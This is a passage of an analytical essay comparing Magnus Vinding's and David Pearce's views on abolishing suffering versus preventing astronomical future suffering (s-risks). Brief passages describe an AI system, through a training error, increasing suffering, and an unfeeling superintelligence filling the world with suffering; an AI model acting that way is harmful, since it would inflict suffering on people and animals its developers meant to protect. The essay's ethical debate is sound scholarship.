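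Vinding has an answer to this, because his own worst-case figure is far larger than the example's. He says space could contain more than ten million times all the suffering that Earth could ever contain, so the worst case would be more than 100 trillion units. He therefore says that preventing suffering from multiplying beyond Earth would make a far bigger difference than abolishing all of it on Earth. But this answer relies more heavily on the most speculative number in the argument.

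The Center on Long-Term Risk gives another reason why abolition can wait while we try to prevent a permanent catastrophe. If no catastrophe occurs, future people may well eliminate severe suffering without our help, since human health and reported life satisfaction have improved and people have come to care about a wider range of beings.

This reasoning is in tension with the rest of the case. Vinding thinks that humanity's values are the main obstacle to abolition, and the case for prioritizing s-risks depends on the possibility that future people will care too little. Someone can consistently believe that future people will probably be kind but might not be, but the more confident we are of their kindness, the less likely we should think the worst futures are. The Center on Long-Term Risk also acknowledges that future people may not help wild animals unless advocates promote the idea soon.

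### Very small probabilities

Many people distrust calculations in which a one-in-a-million chance outweighs everything else. If a large enough disaster can make up for any improbability, whoever imagines the largest disaster gets to set everyone's priorities. Critics call such reasoning Pascalian, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God.

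Vinding shares some of this distrust. In a blog post called *Effective altruism and common sense*, he discusses quantum immortality, the idea that some version of each person survives forever in some branch of the universe. He rejects the suggestion that we should give it much weight just because it might be true, and says many risks are "much less Pascallian and far more worthy of our attention".

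He puts s-risks on the respectable side of this line. In the book, Vinding accepts that they would not deserve priority if their probability were negligible, but he thinks the two conditions, the many routes, and the historical precedents show that it is not. He doesn't estimate the probability or claim that astronomical suffering is the most likely outcome, and he says his argument would hold even if a future free of suffering were more likely. The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges some reasons to think the probability is very low: there is no direct evidence of s-risks, and most intelligent agents would have aims other than causing suffering.

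Vinding's reply concerns how likely the catastrophe is, but critics may be more worried that their own work is unlikely to make any difference. A catastrophe could have a 5 percent chance of happening, and a thousand dedicated people might still change that chance by only one in a million. Work on s-risks shares this weakness with campaigning for abolition, since any one campaigner is also very unlikely to change when abolition happens.

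A more serious difficulty is that work on the distant future might do harm. Suppose the second campaign in the example has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the terrible future, but also a 0.9-in-a-million chance of causing it. The expected saving falls from 10 units to 1. If causing it were slightly more likely than preventing it, the campaign would be worse than doing nothing. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities accurately enough to tell which is more likely.

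The Center on Long-Term Risk describes how developers might train an AI system to reduce suffering but, through an error, produce one that increases it. A system whose goals had nothing to do with suffering would be less likely to fail in this way. The flexibility that Vinding values in people who care about suffering reduces this danger, but they may still not discover a mistake in time.

### "Abolish" or "minimise"

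Vinding's last argument in the essay is that describing the goal as abolishing suffering encourages people to see anything short of complete success as failure. They may then undervalue work that makes a terrible future less terrible, because a great deal of suffering would remain.

He connects this with proportion bias, the tendency to care more about helping 10 of 10 individuals than 10 of 100. In the book, Vinding cites a study of the bias, *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997), in which Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked people how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when 15,000 people were at risk, and 100,000, about eleven times as many, when 290,000 were at risk.

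If people judge efforts to reduce suffering in the same way, they may prefer ending all suffering on a small planet to preventing much more elsewhere. The experiment makes this plausible, but its participants were judging medical grants. We also cannot learn from it whether the word "abolish" makes the bias worse.

Vinding finds an example of the risk in Pearce's own writing. Pearce has suggested that if we abolish suffering, and are absolutely sure that we have done everything we can to end it elsewhere, perhaps we should forget that it ever existed. Vinding replies that we should never forget, because societies are too complex for anyone to be certain that suffering will not return. Someone who aims to minimise suffering would always have a reason to watch for its return.

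Vinding also thinks the word attracts avoidable objections. People can easily think of reasons why removing all suffering might be dangerous, such as the uses of pain and low mood. Far fewer people would object to reducing intense suffering, which is also more obviously urgent. Campaigners who call for complete abolition may have to spend their time defending the removal of mild disappointment instead of winning support for ending agony.

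His deeper objection is that the two descriptions refer to different goals. He says it would be "quite a coincidence" if the actions that made complete abolition most likely were also the ones that minimised expected extreme suffering. For example, faster technological progress might make complete abolition more likely, but also make a careless civilisation more likely to spread suffering through space. Someone who wanted to maximise the chance of abolition might therefore welcome progress even if it could increase expected suffering.

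Vinding uses the same reasoning against people who think the best way to reduce suffering is to persuade humans not to have children. He borrows an example in which someone argues that giving money to the opera is the best way to support the arts and then, when told that the real aim is human welfare, says it is also the best way to improve human welfare. Both claims could be true, but that would be a coincidence, and believing it requires a good argument.

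The same reasoning applies to Vinding's own strategy. He thinks making people more willing to reduce suffering is the most promising way both to prevent worst-case outcomes and to advance abolition. He can explain this overlap by pointing out that people who care about suffering are flexible. But Pearce could try to explain the coincidence in his own view too, so the objection puts the burden of proof on him without showing that he is wrong.

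Vinding would still include abolition in a "communication portfolio", but not as the main message. He acknowledges that many people find merely reducing suffering too bleak a goal and lose interest, whereas a hopeful vision may keep them involved. Proportion bias may even help, because if people are drawn to complete solutions, the promise of a world without suffering could attract supporters whom a more accurate description of the goal would not.

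## Pearce's case for priority and Vinding's answers, 2021 to 2026

Towards the end of his 2021 essay, Vinding reports that he and Pearce have agreed in conversation that avoiding worst-case outcomes is plausibly the main priority for reducing expected suffering. He then asks why we should think that promoting the abolitionist project is the best way to avoid them, or even one of the best. He doubts that it belongs among the top ten causes.

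This agreement is a large concession by Pearce, because he can no longer answer that the worst futures are too remote to plan for. But Vinding is describing private conversations, and Pearce has been more guarded about the far future in writing. Pearce does not appear to have published a reply to the essay, and Vinding's interview with him about digital minds predates it. Tomasik links to a discussion with Pearce at the end of his own essay, but no text of that discussion has been found. Pearce's side therefore has to come from two replies that Vinding considers and from what Pearce has told other audiences.

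### Smallpox

Eradicating smallpox on Earth was plausibly the best way to make sure nobody would ever carry it into space, and perhaps the same is true of suffering.

Vinding gives two answers. First, smallpox was a single infectious disease that did nothing useful for its victims, whereas suffering evolved because it has functions in animals. Removing suffering would be much harder and could have unintended effects on how minds work. Second, even someone whose main worry was smallpox in space might do better to leave eradication to others. Governments and large organisations would already be paying for it, so an extra volunteer would change little, while far fewer people would be trying to stop the spread of species that could catch the disease.

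One can take the first answer further. Smallpox is very unlikely to evolve again, but natural selection or a careless or cruel engineer could bring suffering back. In a May 2025 interview on the websites of BLTC Research, Pearce says that "multiple genetic safeguards" could protect a world without suffering. But somebody would have to maintain the safeguards wherever life spread. Whether they did would depend on their values and institutions, which Vinding wants to address first.

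The second answer is less convincing, because no government is trying to abolish suffering in every species, and an extra campaigner for abolition joins a tiny movement. Vinding is right that the best use of marginal resources can differ from what humanity as a whole should do, but the example doesn't show that it differs here.

Timing also weakens the comparison. Eradicating suffering on Earth protects other planets only if it happens before anyone settles them, but Pearce said in 2025 that suffering probably has "at least several centuries left to run its course". If people settle other planets sooner, they and their animals will bring the capacity to suffer with them.

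### Blueprints and hope

Perhaps people do little about suffering because they think it is inevitable. Pearce argues that people cannot seriously debate what should become of sentient life until they know what technology could achieve. If he is right, publishing a technical plan can itself change people's values, and Vinding's contrast between working on values and working on technology is much less sharp.

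Vinding finds some merit in this, but points to factory farming, which Pearce himself calls the greatest source of severe and readily avoidable suffering in the world today. Ending factory farming is technically simple, yet most people still pay for its products. Vinding concludes that people mostly fail to act because they give little thought to the suffering of others, especially animals.

The example shows that having a solution is not enough. It is less informative about wild animals, because nobody yet has a solution for them that people could refuse to adopt. A plan might change more minds in their case.

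Pearce's explanation of why factory farming persists also counts against the blueprint argument. In the 2025 interview, he says factory farming is "appallingly cheap" and still spreading, while cultured meat has been painfully slow to reach the shops. He expects animal-free products to displace it later this century, and people to outlaw what remains once doing so requires no sacrifice. On this account, people change their behaviour in response to a cheap product rather than a plan on paper, which supports developing the technology but not advocacy that only describes it.

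Vinding says how best to motivate people is an empirical question. He would be surprised if blueprints were the best method, and he finds it more promising to show people horrific examples of suffering and give them reasoned arguments. He offers no evidence comparing these methods.

He does grant that a hopeful vision recruits people, so he keeps abolition in his "communication portfolio". He adds that news of gene therapies for particular kinds of suffering might also persuade people that something can be done. Pearce's vision recruited both Vinding and Tomasik, who went on to work mainly on something else. This suggests that the vision can do a lot of good as an introduction even if it isn't the best project to work on afterwards.

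But we hear from the people the vision attracted, and much less from those who lost interest when they read about redesigning predators. Plainer writing can recruit people too. When Vinding announced his latest book in 2026, one reader commented that an earlier one had led them to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and that they now worked full-time on improving others' lives.

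### Pearce on the far future

In 2021 Pearce answered a question on Quora about longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future matter most. His answer, republished as *David Pearce on Longtermism*, is mainly about effective altruists who hope for a vast and happy civilisation, and is not addressed to Vinding.

Pearce calls himself a longtermist "in a sense". He describes germline engineering as an "ultra-longtermist" policy because genes can last for as long as there is life, so a change to the germline could benefit every later generation. If he is right, abolishing suffering is itself a project for the future, rather than a project for the present that competes with projects for the future.

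Pearce's main worry about longtermism is that it may distract people from suffering that exists now. He compares longtermism to the Spanish Inquisition. If the inquisitor Torquemada had been right about heaven and hell, torturing people briefly to save them from eternal torment might have been defensible, but he was wrong, and the victims suffered for nothing. Pearce says it would be unfair to push this parallel far, since longtermists don't intend to torment anyone. But he thinks they may be neglecting real victims because of the mistaken metaphysical belief that computers can host minds. He adds that other solar systems may be too far away for sentient biological beings to reach.

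Together, these two doubts are the most serious challenge to Vinding in Pearce's writing. If computers cannot feel and animals cannot cross interstellar space, suffering may never spread far beyond Earth. Vinding claims that space could contain more than ten million times as much suffering as Earth ever could, but that claim would then be irrelevant.

Vinding could reply that Pearce might be wrong, and that even a 1 percent chance of suffering spreading on that scale would put the expected potential for suffering at 100,000 times Earth's total. He could also reply that machines might carry frozen embryos or microbes to planets that no living passenger could reach. These replies make the danger harder to dismiss, but they also make Vinding's case depend on another uncertain step.

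Pearce says humanity will not redesign ecosystems out of compassion while it is still harming animals in factory farms and slaughterhouses, so he wants effective altruists to tackle those now. In the short run, he could therefore campaign alongside people who share Vinding's priorities.

### Would happier people be less dangerous?

Pearce also argues that ending involuntary suffering would reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation. He reasons that people who love life do not want to destroy the world. He suspects that many powerful people who are not depressed would also want to destroy it if they failed. In March 1945, for example, Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's infrastructure.

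Gaetan Selle, a French video producer who interviewed Pearce for his podcast, develops the argument in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Selle observes that technology keeps increasing the harm a small group can do. Someone with a sword could kill a handful of people, but someone who engineered a pathogen in a basement might kill billions. He gives the example of Andreas Lubitz, a pilot with a history of severe depression who deliberately crashed an airliner in 2015, killing himself and 149 others. Mass surveillance might stop such people, but it could also lead to totalitarianism. Selle instead proposes removing the motive by raising people's baseline mood with gene editing.

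He gives longtermists two more reasons to be interested. Germline changes would last, since happy descendants would be unlikely to reintroduce genes that make them suffer. A generation that adopted Pearce's goal might also establish it as a value that civilisation keeps for thousands of years. The World Health Organization already defines health as "complete physical, mental and social well-being".

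Selle admits his idea is "very likely deeply flawed". People may not accept the treatment, or accept it only after the most dangerous period has passed. One commenter cites Tomasik's forecast that machines will replace biological life, and concludes that AI safety probably matters far more.

Another difficulty is that the plan has to reach nearly everyone. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people could each destroy civilisation, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of trying and succeeding in any given year. The chance of disaster that year is about 63 percent. If gene editing makes 900 of them harmless, the chance falls to about 10 percent a year, so the cumulative risk reaches 63 percent after ten years instead of one. Pearce himself says that existing genomes will persist unless all prospective parents worldwide agree to edit their children's.

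Pearce reassures people that hedonic recalibration can leave their values and preferences unchanged, so they would not have to adopt someone else's idea of paradise. This creates another problem, because a dictator who kept his values might also keep his wish to destroy whatever he could not rule. Pearce could answer that defeat would no longer feel unbearable, so the wish would never arise. This is possible, but nobody has tested it.

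Even if the argument succeeds, it does not answer Vinding's question. Pearce offers it to people whose main concern is existential risk, and says that his own is not. Astronomical suffering generally requires a civilisation that survives and spreads, so making extinction less likely could make s-risks more likely. Contented people can also be indifferent to suffering, so adapting the argument to say that happier rulers would be less cruel may not help. The people who built and paid for factory farming were mostly indifferent to animals, and there is no reason to think that they were especially miserable.

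Pearce is suspicious of his own conclusion that a single programme appears to serve the short, medium and long term, and to suit both those who want to minimise suffering and those who want to maximise pleasure. He calls this concordance "highly suspect" and says he does not trust his judgement or motivations here. Vinding (2021) warns of the same problem, which he calls "suspicious convergence", in *Antinatalism and reducing suffering*, the essay behind his argument about not having children.

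Pearce can explain part of the coincidence, because a heritable change helps the child who first receives it as well as that child's descendants. This explains why germline engineering might be good for both the present and the future, but not why it would be the best option for either.

### "A thinker's big idea"

Vinding criticised Pearce more personally in *Controlling for a thinker's big idea* (September 2023). He argues that people who become known for a big idea tend to overstate its importance, much as football fans overrate their team. He also cites studies in which participants could earn money by convincing others that they had done well in an intelligence test. These participants tended to be overconfident, which made them more persuasive. Vinding therefore advises readers to be sceptical of a thinker's assessment of their own big idea.

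Pearce is one of Vinding's five main examples. Vinding says he strongly supports the abolitionist project in principle, but thinks Pearce is overconfident that pushing for it is the best use of marginal resources. Because bad values and politics could lead to worst-case outcomes, Vinding thinks it is probably more pressing to improve institutions and get humanity to give more priority to reducing suffering. At the very least, he says, it is quite uncertain which priorities are best.

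This is a reason to check Pearce's claims carefully, but not evidence that they are false. Vinding does not quote Pearce making the claim about marginal resources, and Pearce sounded less certain in his 2021 answer, where he asked himself what the best way forward was for effective altruism and replied, "I'm not sure." Vinding acknowledges that the same scepticism should apply to any idea he promotes. His own reputation is tied to suffering-focused ethics, so the same caution applies to his claim that spreading concern for suffering is among the best things to do.

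### Vinding's later priorities

By then Vinding had turned to politics. In *Reasoned Politics* (2022), he tries to work out which policies would do most to relieve severe suffering. Vinding explains that research at the Center for Reducing Suffering suggests making politics less polarised and antagonistic, because polarisation probably makes very bad outcomes more likely, partly by helping malevolent people gain power. In an endorsement on Vinding's website, Pearce calls the book "a compelling case for a new kind of politics". He evidently does not see political reform as a rival to abolition.

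Vinding admits that he does not expect his vision to be realised on a large scale any time soon. He compares it to universal literacy, which would have seemed absurdly optimistic a few hundred years ago. This weakens the possible objection that Pearce's project should rank below political reform because it will take generations. But modest political improvements could help soon, even if Vinding's full vision is never achieved. Some of Pearce's tools, such as embryo screening, could also help soon, though a world without suffering could not arrive that quickly.

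Vinding applied similar reasoning to AI in *Thoughts on AI pause* (2024). He sees a "massive moral urgency" in avoiding horrific futures controlled by AI, and a similar urgency in avoiding horrific futures controlled by humans. He does not oppose campaigning for a pause in AI development, but doubts that it is among the best ways to reduce future suffering. He gives higher priority to research on preventing the worst failures of AI and to persuading people to prioritize s-risks more. As with abolition, he allows that the work may be worthwhile and then asks whether something else would do more.

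He has also addressed the danger that people working on the far future will lose touch with real suffering, a concern close to Pearce's worry about distraction. In a post on his website, he gives reasons to help nearby insects even if one's main priority is to reduce s-risks. Helping them usually requires almost no sacrifice, he says, and it may strengthen people's commitment and their concern for neglected creatures. It also keeps people from only thinking and talking about reducing suffering.

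A deeper challenge to his priorities is the claim that nobody can tell whether any action will reduce or increase suffering in the long run. In *Reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness* (2025), Vinding doubts that we are that ignorant, but asks what would follow if we were. Suppose we give 95 percent weight to the view that all consequences matter equally, and 5 percent to the view that we should focus on consequences we can realistically assess. If the first view gives no guidance, we can follow the second, however little weight it has. In one of his illustrative models, 99 percent of the value we can influence lies within the next 700 years. In another, which allows for expansion into space, virtually all of it lies within the next 10,000 years.

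Vinding does not apply this to his disagreement with Pearce, but it could matter a great deal. A horizon of 700 years would exclude most of the astronomical suffering Vinding wants to prevent, but not much of Pearce's programme. The programme might still be excluded, because nobody can realistically assess how campaigning today will affect genomes in the year 2500. Work that prevents suffering soon, such as helping farmed animals, would probably do best. Vinding would use this reasoning only if the long-term view gave no guidance at all, so it has not changed his priorities.

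Vinding's newest book, *Compassionate Purpose*, came out in May 2026 and is about becoming a more effective helper without burning out. It completes a series on reducing suffering, following his earlier books on ethics and politics. The topics fit his view that the main obstacles are people's values, institutions and willingness to act.

### Pearce after thirty years

Pearce's priorities have also changed little. In the 2025 interview, given thirty years after *The Hedonistic Imperative*, he says that gene drives and recent advances in AI surprised him, but he still expects progress to be slow. He says the scandal over gene-edited babies in China has stalled germline engineering, and that routine gene therapy to improve mood is "decades away at best". People would also have to consent to the redesign of nature, he adds.

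Pearce does not expect AI to take over the world, and he still thinks digital computers cannot feel. If he is wrong about that, he says, the abolitionist project "would be transformed". He also says an unfeeling superintelligence could fill the world with suffering without understanding what it was doing. He thus accepts that a worst-case outcome is possible in principle even if computers never become conscious, which is close to Vinding's position.

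Their expectations of the future differ mainly in emphasis. Pearce thinks the long-term future is most likely "sublime", because people who can choose how happy to be will keep choosing to be happier. Vinding can accept this, because his argument is about how much suffering the less likely futures would contain. Pearce's optimism may help Vinding's case. If people will choose happiness anyway, campaigning for abolition mainly makes it happen sooner, whereas preventing a catastrophe could change the outcome permanently. But for Pearce, abolishing suffering sooner matters enormously, because he expects hundreds of years of misery before it happens.

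### How Vinding ranks abolition

In a 2021 essay, Vinding judged that campaigning for abolition is probably better than most other things people could do, but not among the most cost-effective. He republished it in his 2023 collection, and his post about big ideas that year is consistent with this view.

The gap between "better than most" and "among the best" could be small or enormous. If a few causes do hundreds of times more good than a typical one, someone who chooses a merely good cause will prevent far less suffering than they could have. Vinding gives no estimate for abolition or for the alternatives he prefers, so we cannot tell from his ranking how large the gap is.

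Some people may still be right to work on abolition. A geneticist, for example, might achieve more by studying people like Jo Cameron than by trying to reform politics. Vinding's wording allows for this, because he asks what the thousand most dedicated people should do with most, not all, of their resources.
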